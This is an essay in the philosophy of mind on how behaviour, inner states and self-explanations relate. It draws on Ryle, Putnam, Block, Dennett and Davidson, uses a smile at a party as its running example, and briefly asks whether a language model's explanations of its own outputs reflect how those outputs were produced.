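# Behaviour, Inner States and an Agent's Explanations of Its Own Actions

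## What we ask when we ask why someone smiled

People explain their own and one another's behaviour by saying what the person believes, wants, feels or intends. They might say that a woman left early because she wanted to catch the train, or that a man frowned because he thought the bill was wrong. Philosophers dispute what makes such explanations true, and psychologists have collected cases in which people sincerely give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. More recently, computer programs have begun to produce fluent explanations of their own output, and researchers now ask some of the same questions about these programs.

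A single smile can raise most of these questions. Ruth is at a party when her friend Tom comes in. Someone just behind him is holding up a camera, and Ruth smiles. Later Tom asks her why she smiled. She might answer "I was pleased to see you", "I was posing for the photograph", or "A muscle twitched".

If the first answer is true, Ruth smiled because of a feeling she had about Tom, though she need not have decided to smile. If the second is true, she smiled on purpose for the picture, and may have felt little about Tom or even been annoyed with him. (Whether a smile is spontaneous or deliberate matters a good deal to the theory of intention.) The third answer differs in kind because it gives only a physical cause for the movement of Ruth's mouth, with no feeling or purpose involved, so in giving it she comes close to denying that she smiled.

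Smiles of the third sort exist. The University of Essex's *Electric emotions* (2023) describes how a team under the psychologist Sebastian Korb applies a painless current to key areas of the face, which briefly moves the muscles into a smile. The French physician Duchenne de Boulogne developed the technique in the nineteenth century. A current inside the skull can have a similar effect. In *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation*, Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006) report that a patient smiled and laughed without mirth when they stimulated the right cingulate gyrus. At low voltages only the opposite side of the face smiled, and the smile spread to both sides as the current rose.

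Tom's problem remains even if these are not smiles, as someone might object, because he sees only the movement of the face. *What's in a Smile?* (2022) starts from a dictionary definition that includes both this movement and the feeling or attitude it expresses. The paper argues that the question of how the two are related depends on how people use the word "smile", so experiments cannot settle it.

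Looking harder would not help him much. Observers who try to tell genuine smiles from posed ones are right about 55% of the time in some studies and closer to 70% in others, with large differences between individuals, according to *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*. The best-known clue is a contraction of the muscle around the eye, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin. Several studies have linked this contraction to enjoyment. But people also produce it when experimenters ask them to pose, and some show it in unpleasant circumstances, according to research reviewed in *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*.

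So Tom asks Ruth why she smiled, and his question combines three. The first, about truth, is whether "I was pleased to see you" can be true only if Ruth had some inner state beyond anything she did or would have done. The second, about knowledge, is how Ruth could know that pleasure, and not the camera, made her smile. The third, about evidence, is whether her saying so gives Tom good reason to believe it.

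Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if pleasure is an inner state, Ruth might have no better view of it than Tom has. And if Ruth works out why she smiled exactly as Tom would, from the circumstances and what she knows about herself, her answer could still be good evidence, as a well-informed friend's opinion is.

### Reasons and other causes

Some terms will keep these questions apart. A *mental attribution* is a statement that an agent (a person, or anything else that acts) believes, wants, feels or intends something. "He thinks the shop is shut" is one. An *inner state* is a state inside the agent, distinct from its behaviour, that is supposed to help cause that behaviour. Most people think of toothache as an inner state, since it can make the sufferer hold her jaw but she could also have it while sitting still.

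A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. A glass has a tendency to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Ruth, likewise, tends to smile at people she likes. Someone can be disposed to do something without having a reason to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which someone turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing good about doing so. He seems not to be acting for a reason, even if he does it regularly.

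A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which an agent acted. If a man takes an umbrella because it is going to rain, his motivating reason is that it is going to rain, which is a consideration about the weather and not about his mind. Most philosophers once took motivating reasons to be the agent's mental states, but this is now a minority view. Goals and feelings do not count as motivating reasons in this sense, even though they move people to act. So when Ruth says that she was posing for the photograph, she is strictly giving her purpose. Her motivating reason was roughly that the photographer was about to press the button.

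The consideration need not be true. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello, since he broods on it and responds to it, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing.

Finally, a *cause* is anything that helps bring something about, whether or not anyone takes it into account. Drinking coffee late in the evening can cause a man to lie awake at night, but it isn't his reason for lying awake.

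A motivating reason and another cause can both lie behind the same act. Suppose Ruth did pose for the camera, because her grandmother would see the picture and like to find her smiling. She had also drunk two glasses of wine, and when sober she hates having her picture taken. If either the thought of her grandmother or the wine had been missing, she would have turned away. A friend who remarks "You only smiled because of the wine" is right that the wine was a cause, but wrong that it was the only one. Ruth makes no mistake if she gives her reason and leaves out the wine.

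The case is harder when both candidates are reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hoovers the house early in the morning and sees two reasons to do it then: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. He may act for both reasons, or he may recognise both and act for only one. The other reason then still favours what he does, but it is not why he does it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. According to the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Davidson did more than anyone to make the causal view dominant.

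### Behaviour and mental states

There are two main kinds of account of what makes a statement like "Ruth was pleased to see Tom" true. On a *behaviour-based account*, what Ruth did and would have done makes it true: she smiled, she crossed the room to him, and she would have kept glancing at the door if he had been late. No hidden state has to exist in addition to this pattern.

On an *internal-state account*, the same statement is true only if Ruth had an inner state of the right kind, and she smiled *because* she was pleased only if that state helped produce the smile. Her behaviour is a sign of the state, but someone could in principle behave just as she did without having it.

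Whichever account is right, observers have to get from behaviour to mental states, and the route looks circular. Malle (2005), in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, explains that people find out what others feel and want by watching what they do, but also make sense of what others do by attributing feelings and wants to them. Tom learns from Ruth's smile that she is pleased, but he has to know that she is pleased in order to take the movement of her mouth as a friendly smile and not as a pose or a twitch. It is unclear how he could start.

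He could try to start from bare movements, such as the corners of the lips rising by a few millimetres. Malle doubts that ordinary observers can do this. Hardly anyone can describe a moving body in purely physical terms, and every tiny variation would need its own description, which the observer would then have to translate into a type of behaviour. Context is only a limited help. Tears at a funeral are a different piece of behaviour from tears after a joke, but an observer who recognises an event as a funeral already knows something about what the people there take themselves to be doing, so the reasoning is circular again.

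We can understand some behaviour from its physical surroundings, such as a scream just after something heavy lands on a foot, or a hand reaching for a cup. Infants learn to tell intentional from unintentional movements between 9 and 18 months, apparently without any notion of beliefs or desires. They seem to use cues like the smoothness of a movement, a second attempt by another path when the first one fails, or an "oops" at the end. Later, children learn that every intentional action has some desire and some belief behind it, so they know to look for both, but they still have to work out which ones explain a particular action.

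An observer can also start from the circumstances, which are often enough on their own to predict a perception or an emotion. Someone whose friend has just walked in is probably pleased, and Tom could guess this without seeing Ruth smile. Desires, beliefs and intentions are harder to predict because they differ more from person to person. To infer them, an observer needs the person's behaviour and usually some knowledge of her past, including how she has explained herself before. So Ruth's first two answers are not equally easy for Tom to work out himself. He can predict her pleasure from his own arrival, but to conclude that she was posing, he would have to know whether she had noticed the camera and what she wanted from the picture.

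This is a plausible story about how observers break into the circle, but it does not support either account over the other. When Tom goes back and forth between Ruth's conduct and her circumstances, he might be gradually identifying a hidden cause of the smile or filling in a pattern that includes the smile.

### The smiler's own answer

Tom can save himself much of this work by asking. An agent's statement about her own states is a *self-report*, and a self-report about why she did something is a *self-explanation*. People usually give self-explanations some special standing, and they have a reason to. As Wiland (2015) puts it in *Reasons for action*, someone who acts for a reason typically knows that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. Ruth does not look in a mirror, or check who was standing in the doorway, before she tells Tom why she smiled. This may be because she has *introspection*,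 a way of learning about her own mental states that others cannot use to learn about them. But she might also be making the same inference Tom would make, only faster and with more background knowledge. The difference matters for the man with the hoover, who knows both of the considerations in favour of hoovering early. It is much less clear how he knows which one moved him, and he would no doubt prefer it to be the one about having no time later.

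Two patients whose doctors stimulated their brains before epilepsy surgery show how a person's explanation of their own behaviour can be partly right and partly wrong. *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation* (Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues, 2011) describes the first, a 55-year-old woman. Electrical current at one site in her left frontal lobe made her laugh and feel mirth six times, in sessions on two different days. She made remarks such as "you guys are making me laugh", but when the doctors asked what was funny, she could not identify anything. She told them it was "as if somebody was joking with me about something".

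The second patient, AK, was a 16-year-old girl treated by the surgeon Itzhak Fried. *The secrets of mirth control* (Singh, 1999) reports that she smiled at a low current, giggled at a higher one and laughed raucously at a higher one still. Each time, Fried asked what was making her laugh, and she named whatever she was looking at. "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that," she told the surgeons.

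AK seems to have been right that she felt amused, and arguably right that she found the surgeons funny, since the current had made almost anything funny. She was sincerely mistaken about what caused her amusement, which psychologists call confabulation. The older woman's laughter had an equally strange cause, but she mostly didn't try to explain it. Nobody can infer from two people with electrodes in their brains how often Ruth would be mistaken. But the cases give Tom a reason to treat "I was pleased" and "that is why I smiled" as separate claims, and to accept that Ruth might be more reliable about the first than the second.

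An agent and an observer sometimes seem to disagree when they are describing different things. Malle discusses an experiment in which people watched a video of a student who had failed to get into medical school. A friend comes in and excitedly announces that he has a place at Harvard. After the friend leaves, the student complains that he was bragging. Viewers overwhelmingly called the student envious, but on Malle's reading the student himself felt something more like righteous anger. Malle thinks both descriptions can be correct, because the student is describing what he consciously feels and the viewers are describing the whole episode, including his situation and conduct. Many emotion words can be used in both ways, since people speak of an angry face as well as of feeling angry.

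If that is right, what Ruth says about whether she was pleased is evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. Tom will consider it along with what he saw, what he knows about her, and how far he trusts her to tell the truth at a party.

### A speaker of another kind

The questions about knowledge and evidence come up again with language models. A *language model* is a computer program that continues text. It breaks the text into small pieces (words or parts of words) and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each piece that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The arithmetic depends on a very large set of stored numbers, often many billions, which developers adjust by training the model on an enormous quantity of mostly human writing and then training it further towards useful answers. *Activations* are the numbers that the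 model computes internally while it processes and produces a particular text. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of what the model is continuing, but the activations may also affect the answer in ways that the chain of thought leaves out. Suppose a user asks a model to recommend one of two restaurants, and then asks why it chose that one. The model produces its explanation piece by piece, as it did the recommendation. Its training text contains many explanations people have given for their choices, so it could produce a sensible one without drawing on anything about how this particular choice came about. It could also draw on the earlier activations, since in most current models these still feed into the computation as the text goes on. The user cannot tell from the wording which of the two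 has happened. Tom cannot rerun the party without the camera, but researchers can run the model again with one thing changed in the request. They can also record the activations or alter them.

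## Mental states as patterns of behaviour

On a behaviour-based account, Ruth's smile is part of her being pleased, not merely a sign of it. Philosophers and psychologists who hold such views are usually called "behaviourists", but the term covers at least three claims, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

### Three claims about behaviour

The oldest claim is about how to do psychology. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that psychologists study behaviour instead of trying to make consciousness a subject of experiments. B. F. Skinner later ruled out physiological processes inside the body as well, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. A psychologist can follow such a rule while having no opinion about what "pleased" means, or while believing that everyone she studies has a rich inner life. Skinner accepted that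 people have toothaches. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he contended that "my toothache is just as physical as my typewriter, though not public", and he thought that science could study how people learn the words for describing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his position mainly as a psychological theory, but also finds in it the rule about method and a claim about what mental words mean.

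That claim about meaning is the one philosophers call *logical* or *analytical* behaviourism. In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, who hoped to state all of science in the language of physics, argued that anyone could in principle translate a sentence about a mind into sentences about bodies. Hempel's example, in an essay of 1935, was "Paul has a toothache". To know what this means, he argued, is to know what would verify it. Paul weeps and makes certain gestures. When someone asks what the matter is, he says "I have a toothache". A dentist finds a decayed tooth with the pulp exposed, and there are changes in Paul's blood pressure and nervous system. For Hempel, the sentence about the toothache was shorthand for the whole list. (About half of the list is medical, so it goes well beyond behaviour in the ordinary sense.)

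Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compares logical behaviourism to the reduction of numbers to sets. Logicians had shown how to treat the number two, for instance, as the set of all two-membered sets. They could then keep everything mathematicians say about numbers without believing in numbers as extra objects. Logical behaviourists hoped to do the same for pains and thoughts, using actual and possible behaviour in place of sets. The logicians worked out their reduction in detail, but nobody ever did this for the mind. Hempel himself later gave up the translation claim.

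The remaining claim, made by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is that many mental words describe a person's dispositions rather than hidden inner events. This version is the most useful for understanding Ruth's smile.

### Vanity and brittle glass

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked a view of the mind that he traced to Descartes. On this view, everyone lives through two histories at once, a public one of what happens to the body and a private one of what happens in the mind. It treats words like "hoping" and "intending" as names for episodes in the private history, and smiles as behaviour that can "betray the mind's moods". Ryle objected that if this were right, no onlooker could be sure that any remark about another person's mind was true, yet people make such remarks all the time, mostly get them right, and correct them when they are wrong.

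He compared the mistake to that of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way the things he has already seen are organised, not another building. By the same reasoning, someone who has watched Ruth smile, cross the room and stay there, and then asks where her pleasure is, may be looking for the wrong sort of thing.

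Ryle's main example is a man who meets a stranger and boasts. Ryle thought that saying the man boasted from vanity is more like saying "the glass broke because it was brittle" than saying it broke because a stone hit it, which would correspond to a pang of vanity setting off the boast. Brittleness is a disposition, not an event that takes place just before the breakage. Likewise, to say the man boasted from vanity is to say that whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, "he does whatever he thinks will produce this admiration and envy", and that the boast was an instance of this.

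The two kinds of explanation are compatible, and a full account of why the glass broke needs both. The glass had been brittle for years, so its brittleness cannot explain why it broke at ten o'clock. It broke then because a stone hit it. Similarly, a man passes the salt because he is polite, but he passes it at that moment because he heard his neighbour ask for it.

There is little reason to posit a pang of vanity as well, since, as Ryle points out, vain people don't report one. If vanity were a recognisable feeling, a vain man would feel it constantly and be the first to know he was vain, but he is usually the last. Similarly, a student who works at symbolic logic out of interest may feel occasional thrills about it, but he is still working out of interest between them. Even if someone did report a twinge of vanity just before boasting, this would be weak evidence that the twinge caused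 the boast, because many other things were happening at the same time.

We settle questions about motives in another way, according to Ryle. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid post for a humble government job during a war. Did he do it from patriotism, or to be exempt from military service? We might ask him, but he may not be frank. So we look at what else he says and does: whether he is generally timid and dislikes being ordered about, or generally cares little for money and would give up a lot to help win the war. Strong feelings count for surprisingly little here. Some people's hearts swell when soldiers march past, but they take care not to march themselves. (Ryle thought that we discover our own motives in much the same way.)

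These arguments are good against a felt pang, but weaker against an inner state that nobody feels, such as a lasting condition of the brain. A physicist, for example, will say that glass is brittle because of how its atoms bond. Ryle replied that people knew that certain wires conduct electricity and that sugar dissolves before anyone had found a hidden process that explained it, so they cannot have been reporting that process. He seems right about what they were reporting, but something hidden may still have to be there for the report to be true.

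### What "because she was pleased" adds

Ruth's smile differs somewhat from the case of vanity. For Ryle, a motive such as vanity is a readiness to do things on purpose, and he says that nobody sighs with relief or winces for a reason. If Ruth smiled spontaneously, he would group her smile with the sighs and treat it as a sign of a mood.

Moods, however, also consist partly of what a person is ready to do. In Ryle's example, a homesick man cannot help thinking of home, resists suggestions that he stay away longer, and is half-hearted about recreations he usually likes. Without these or similar tendencies, we would not call him homesick, whatever feelings he reported. Ryle says much the same about enjoyment. On his account, to enjoy digging is to dig wholeheartedly, without wanting to be doing anything else, rather than to dig and also have a pleasant feeling.

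On this view, when Ruth says that she smiled because she was pleased to see Tom, she is not reporting an event that took place between his arrival and her smile. His arrival set off the smile, as a stone breaks a brittle glass, and "because she was pleased" describes the readiness it acted on, as "brittle" describes the glass. Her explanation tells Tom what he wanted to know. It rules out a twitch or a pose, and it entitles him to infer that she would have smiled if there had been no camera, that she will be in no hurry to get away from him, and that she would have been a little disappointed if he had turned out to be someone else. Ryle called a statement that licenses such inferences an "inference ticket".

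A disposition can be temporary. A pan handle, for example, is apt to burn people only while it is hot. So Ruth's pleasure could be a disposition like brittleness or vanity, even though those are lasting traits and her pleasure may last only twenty minutes.

Critics object that this kind of explanation no longer gives a cause for the behaviour. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who tends to act jealously with little provocation. We naturally suppose that his jealous feelings cause this pattern of behaviour. But if his jealousy just is the tendency, it cannot cause the pattern, since nothing causes itself. Ryle would accept that the disposition is not a cause, because he took causes to be events. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, regards this contrast between reasons and causes as one of the less commendable parts of the theory. He notes that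 other philosophers speak of "dispositional causes" and would count a pane's brittleness among the causes of its breaking. Davidson's more radical reply is that reasons are themselves causes.

### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Ryle predicted that readers would "harmlessly" stigmatise his book as behaviourist, and scholars still disagree about whether the label fits. Place thinks it does, if it refers to a view about language. People can learn a word from one another only if they can attend together to the things it applies to. Place argues that mental words must therefore mainly describe and explain what others can observe, rather than report private experience. He traces this line of thought to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose unpublished notes Ryle had almost certainly read.

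The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that Ryle never claimed that each sentence about a mental state could be translated into a set of sentences about what the person would do, though he is usually read that way. He thought that the things a person might do because he believes the earth is round form an open-ended list, which includes things he would imagine or say silently to himself, where no one else can observe them. Ryle criticised those who reduce thinking to noises and movements about as firmly as he criticised Descartes. He compared the followers of Descartes to soldiers in a ruined fort, and their materialist opponents to soldiers who see that the fort is ruined and take up positions in its shadow.

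The encyclopedia seems to be right that Ryle was not trying to translate mental words into behavioural ones. His account of vanity mentions what the vain man *thinks* will win him admiration, which would be a very careless slip if translation were his aim. But if a disposition can lead to silent thoughts and daydreams, then Ryle's account is only partly based on behaviour. It still rejects the idea of a special event of vanity or pleasure behind each act, but it allows for some private events.

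### Trying to define "pleased"

Anyone who does want a translation soon runs into trouble. Two philosophers, Roderick Chisholm in the United States and Peter Geach in Britain, made the difficulty well known in 1957. It is easiest to see by attempting a definition:

*Ruth is pleased that Tom has come if she would smile on seeing him, and not otherwise.*

This fails in both directions. Ruth might be pleased and not smile, because she has left her glasses at home and takes the man in the doorway for the caterer. She might recognise him but keep a straight face because her sister, who can't stand Tom, is watching. Or she might be dismayed to see him and smile out of politeness. The definition needs some conditions:

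*Ruth is pleased that Tom has come if she would smile on seeing him, provided that she believes it is Tom and does not want to hide what she feels or to pretend.*

This is better, but "believes", "want", "feels" and "pretend" are all mental words. A translation into behaviour has to get rid of them, so we need further definitions. Perhaps Ruth believes that the man is Tom if she would say "Tom" when asked who he was. But she would say it only if she understood the question and wanted to answer honestly. Perhaps she wants to hide her feelings from her sister if she would keep a straight face whenever her sister was looking. But she would do so only if she *noticed* her sister looking and believed that a smile would give her away. Each time we define one mental word by what Ruth would do, we have to mention another belief or wish, and sooner or later we need the word we started with.

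The problem remains even if the definition says only that pleased people *normally* smile. Putnam argues that pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals, so nothing about behaviour follows from "she is in pain" alone, not even that she will normally or probably act in a certain way.

The circularity is also a more serious problem than the length of the list. Some philosophers could accept that a complete definition of "pleased" might have to mention infinitely many situations, but they could not accept a definition that contains the word "pleased".

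The behaviourist's best reply is to stop defining mental words one at a time. In a crossword, many answers are uncertain until the solver has filled in the ones that cross them. The clues constrain the whole grid, so the solver's reasoning is not circular. Similarly, when Tom decides that Ruth is pleased, he relies on a set of assumptions about what she believes, wants and feels, and he tests the set against everything she does. If she greets him as though he were the caterer, he revises his view of what she believes but not of what she feels. A behaviourist can say that her actual and possible conduct makes the whole set true, even though no single attribution corresponds to its own piece of conduct.

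I think most critics of this reply would have to admit that it works, but it gives up Hempel's claim, since it no longer offers translations of single sentences. More than one set of attributions may also fit the same behaviour. Ruth may be pleased and fairly open about her feelings, or she may dislike Tom but be extraordinarily polite and determined that he should never find out. With enough ingenuity, someone could make the second story fit any number of smiles. The behaviourist has to say either that the simpler story is true, or that there is no fact about which story is right when two fit equally well.

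### People who never show pain

Putnam's own objection relies on a thought experiment rather than on definitions. He imagines a community of "super-spartans" whose adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, scream, sweat or grit their teeth. They sometimes mention that they are in agony, but in pleasant, well-modulated voices. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and behaving this way takes great effort of will.

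A behaviourist might point out that the children will presumably cry until they have learnt not to, so Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' ideals, and suppress their pain from the start. A behaviourist might still cite the calm reports of pain, so Putnam adds another community, the "X-worlders", who have given up even talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and that he mustn't, because it would disgrace his family. If the story makes sense, there can be pain without any pain behaviour.

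The defender may object that the example does not make sense, because no possible test could tell an X-worlder from someone who really had never felt pain. Putnam replies that this is true only of tests of overt behaviour. Scientists might discover waves coming from human brains and find a simple way to decode them into unspoken thoughts. If the same method turned the waves from X-worlders' brains into coherent complaints about pain, it would be perverse to insist that they felt none. Similarly, astronomers conclude from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that there is cadmium in the sun, though nobody has gone there to check that heated cadmium produces those lines. Putnam admits that later evidence could overturn the conclusion about the X-worlders, as it could any other scientific conclusion.

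Putnam supports the story by comparing pain to polio. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had not had the disease. The word "polio" kept its meaning, because it had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. Putnam thinks "pain" similarly refers to the normal cause of wincing and groaning. A cause is not made up of its effects, and it can occur without them.

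The behaviourist has a better answer than the one about testing. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still brittle, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Similarly, an X-worlder who would scream if he stopped caring about his family's honour still has a disposition to scream, which he holds back by an effort of will. So the story shows that pain doesn't require actual pain behaviour, but it is less clear that pain doesn't require a disposition to it. However, the behaviourist has to describe what holds the scream back, and that description will mention what the X-worlder wants and what he thinks would disgrace his family. This brings back the circle, and with it the need to attribute a whole set of mental states at once.

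Pain is also the best case for Putnam's argument. Ryle thought that pains were sensations and that sensations really occur. He never said that pains were dispositions. It is harder to imagine a community of people who are delighted to see their friends but would never seek them out, think about them fondly or be sorry to see them go. Super-spartans are therefore a strong objection to Hempel, but a much weaker one to a Rylean account of being pleased.

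### A machine that looks up its replies

Behaviourism must also explain the opposite cases, in which the behaviour is present but the mental state seems to be missing. *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language* takes as its problem the remark that Jones was showing all the symptoms of anger but was possibly not really angry. A behaviourist can easily explain this if Jones is an actor. He behaves like an angry man on stage but does not have the same dispositions, since an angry man would still be fuming after the play ended and Jones would not.

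To answer this reply, a critic needs something that has all the right dispositions. The philosopher Ned Block described one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea that to be intelligent is to be able to keep up a sensible conversation, whatever the other speaker says. Suppose a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. The programmers have listed every possible conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with that remark and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

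Block's machine would give a sensible answer to anything the judge said, but only by looking it up in a list its programmers had written. If the judge asked why it had recommended one novel over another, it would give a plausible reason, because that exchange is in the list too. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, two things could behave alike in every possible conversation while only one of them was intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on how the behaviour is produced.

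Nobody could build this machine. If the judge makes thirty remarks in the hour and has only a thousand to choose from each time, the conversation can go in 10<sup>90</sup> different ways, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block did not think this mattered, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim as well as a real one.

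Whether Block's example refutes behaviourism depends on what the behaviourist was claiming. If the claim was about the meaning of "intelligent", the example does seem to refute it. If the claim was that anything in our universe that could converse like this would in fact be intelligent, the size of the list supports it. A machine that cannot store all the replies has to work them out somehow, and perhaps anything that can do that deserves to be called intelligent. But this defence relies on behaviour being good evidence of something about how the machine works, and a thoroughgoing behaviourist wanted to say that how it works is irrelevant.

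A defender might also say that the judge is really talking to the programmers, who thought of all the sensible replies in advance, much as someone who reads a letter is hearing from its author. That is true, as Block himself says, but it doesn't help the behaviourist much. Behaviourists were supposed to find intelligence wherever the right behaviour was, and this defence attributes the intelligence to the programmers rather than to the machine that produces the behaviour.

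### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the behaviour-based account its strongest modern form. He drops the search for definitions and accepts that we attribute beliefs and desires in sets. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do.

We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when we predict that a pan of water will boil. We can also rely on its design, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because someone has set it for seven, even if we don't know what is inside. Or we can treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will act in the way that would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.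 Dennett calls this last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, anything whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that belief can be a pattern in behaviour without being a convenient fiction, because a pattern can be real without being an extra object. A faulty machine might print a picture of black and white stripes with one dot in a hundred wrong. Someone could describe it dot by dot, or could say "stripes, except for the following dots". The shorter description works because the stripes are really there, and anyone who failed to see them would have to use the longer one.

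(Descriptions of people's minds are also imperfect, as "stripes" is, because people forget things and act foolishly.)

Dennett asks us to imagine Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a human body from its particles. When a stockbroker orders some shares, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, such as by letter or from another telephone, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these ways have in common, they have missed something real.

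A thermostat is a useful test of the theory because it is a borderline case. We could correctly predict its behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and turns on the heating when it believes the room is colder. But "it switches on below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as much, so talk of wants and beliefs adds nothing. Dennett also notes that the thermostat's supposed beliefs have little to do with heat, since the same switch connected to a float in a water tank would control the water level. To have a belief that was definitely about the temperature of a room, it would need more ways of detecting the temperature and doing something about it. He does not think there is a sharp line at which such additions produce a real believer, so he is willing to treat the thermostat as a very simple case of one.

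The intentional stance is much more useful for a chess program. The program's opponent can't work out its next move from the circuits, or even from the instructions in the program, which may take many millions of steps for each move. But if she assumes that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see that its queen is under attack, she can predict that it will move the queen or protect it. She will sometimes be wrong, and she often won't know which of several good moves to expect. Still, the stance gives her useful predictions that she could not in practice get any other way.

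Dennett describes a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know before a game, but no line of the program contained such a rule. The tendency emerged from how many other instructions worked together. If the remark was nevertheless true, then a belief can explain and predict what something does even though no separate inner state corresponds to that belief.

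Opponents can reply that the remark was only a figure of speech, and that the program had a habit, not an opinion. They can also bring back Block's machine, whose behaviour we could predict from the intentional stance as well as we can predict a person's. Dennett responds that the machine would be impossibly large. He is interested in what makes attributions true of things that could exist, and among those, only something with a fairly sophisticated organisation could produce so rich a pattern. This is a reasonable way to limit the theory, but it leaves him without a very satisfying answer to someone who wants to know why the machine, if it existed, would not be a believer.

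On Dennett's view, Tom has a fairly definite way to find out whether Ruth was pleased at the party. If she was, he should expect her to look at him rather than the lens, and to keep smiling after the photographer has lowered the camera. If she was posing, he should expect her smile to fade once the photographer has taken the picture. Her pleasure is real if attributing it to her predicts her behaviour across many situations better than the alternatives do.

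But Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially and predict equally well, and that there would then be no deeper fact about which one gave her real beliefs. Suppose the man who hoovers early knows both that he will have no time later and that the noise will annoy his neighbour, and that either consideration would have been enough without the other. Suppose also that nothing else he says, thinks or does favours one explanation over the other. On a behaviour-based account, there is then no further question about which consideration moved him. Anyone who believes that only one did needs something besides the pattern to make that true, and the obvious candidate is a cause inside him.

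## Mental states as inner causes, and whether a true explanation requires them

The search for a cause inside the man who hoovers early can begin just as well with Ruth, and her case gives a general argument for inner states:

1. "Ruth smiled because she was pleased to see Tom", or some explanation like it, is true.
2. It is true only if her being pleased helped to cause the smile.
3. Only something that exists can help to cause anything.
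4. What helped to cause the smile was an inner state, and not a pattern in her behaviour.

Therefore Ruth had an inner state, namely that of being pleased.

Everyone agrees that something in Ruth's brain moved her face, and Ryle would not have objected to that. The stronger conclusion is that some state inside her *was* her being pleased, and that without it her answer to Tom would have been false. That is a lot to infer about her inner states from a remark at a party, so it is reasonable to suspect one of the premises.

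The third is unlikely to be where the argument fails. Plants sometimes die because nobody watered them, and a failure to water is hardly a thing that exists. But being pleased is not a failure or an absence, so examples like this don't help someone resist the argument.

### Having a reason and acting for it

The best-known argument for premise 2 is in the 1963 paper that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). It is about things people do for reasons. In Davidson's view, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and believes that her own action is of that kind. He calls this pair her "primary reason". (So he uses "reason" for states of the agent, whereas a motivating reason, as defined earlier, is the consideration she acts on. His argument works with either usage.)

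Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that an agent's attitude and belief explain an action simply by showing what made it worth doing from the agent's point of view. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Ruth wants to please her grandmother and believes that smiling in a photograph would do so. She smiles just as the photographer presses the button, but she has forgotten about the camera and is smiling at Tom. Her attitude and belief make smiling sensible, but they do not explain why she smiled because, according to Davidson, they did not cause her to smile.

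The philosopher A. I. Melden had suggested that the setting could explain an action without appeal to an inner cause. When a driver raises his arm, we understand the movement once we see that he is coming to a turn, knows he ought to signal and knows how. Davidson pointed out that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other purpose, such as waving to a friend. We can tell from the setting that he had a reason to signal, but not that he acted on it.

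Davidson also had to show that reasons *could* be causes. One objection was that beliefs and desires are states, whereas causes are events. He answered that we often name a state as a cause, as when we say that a plate broke because it had a crack, and that there is usually a suitable event as well. For example, the driver signalled when he noticed his turn coming up.

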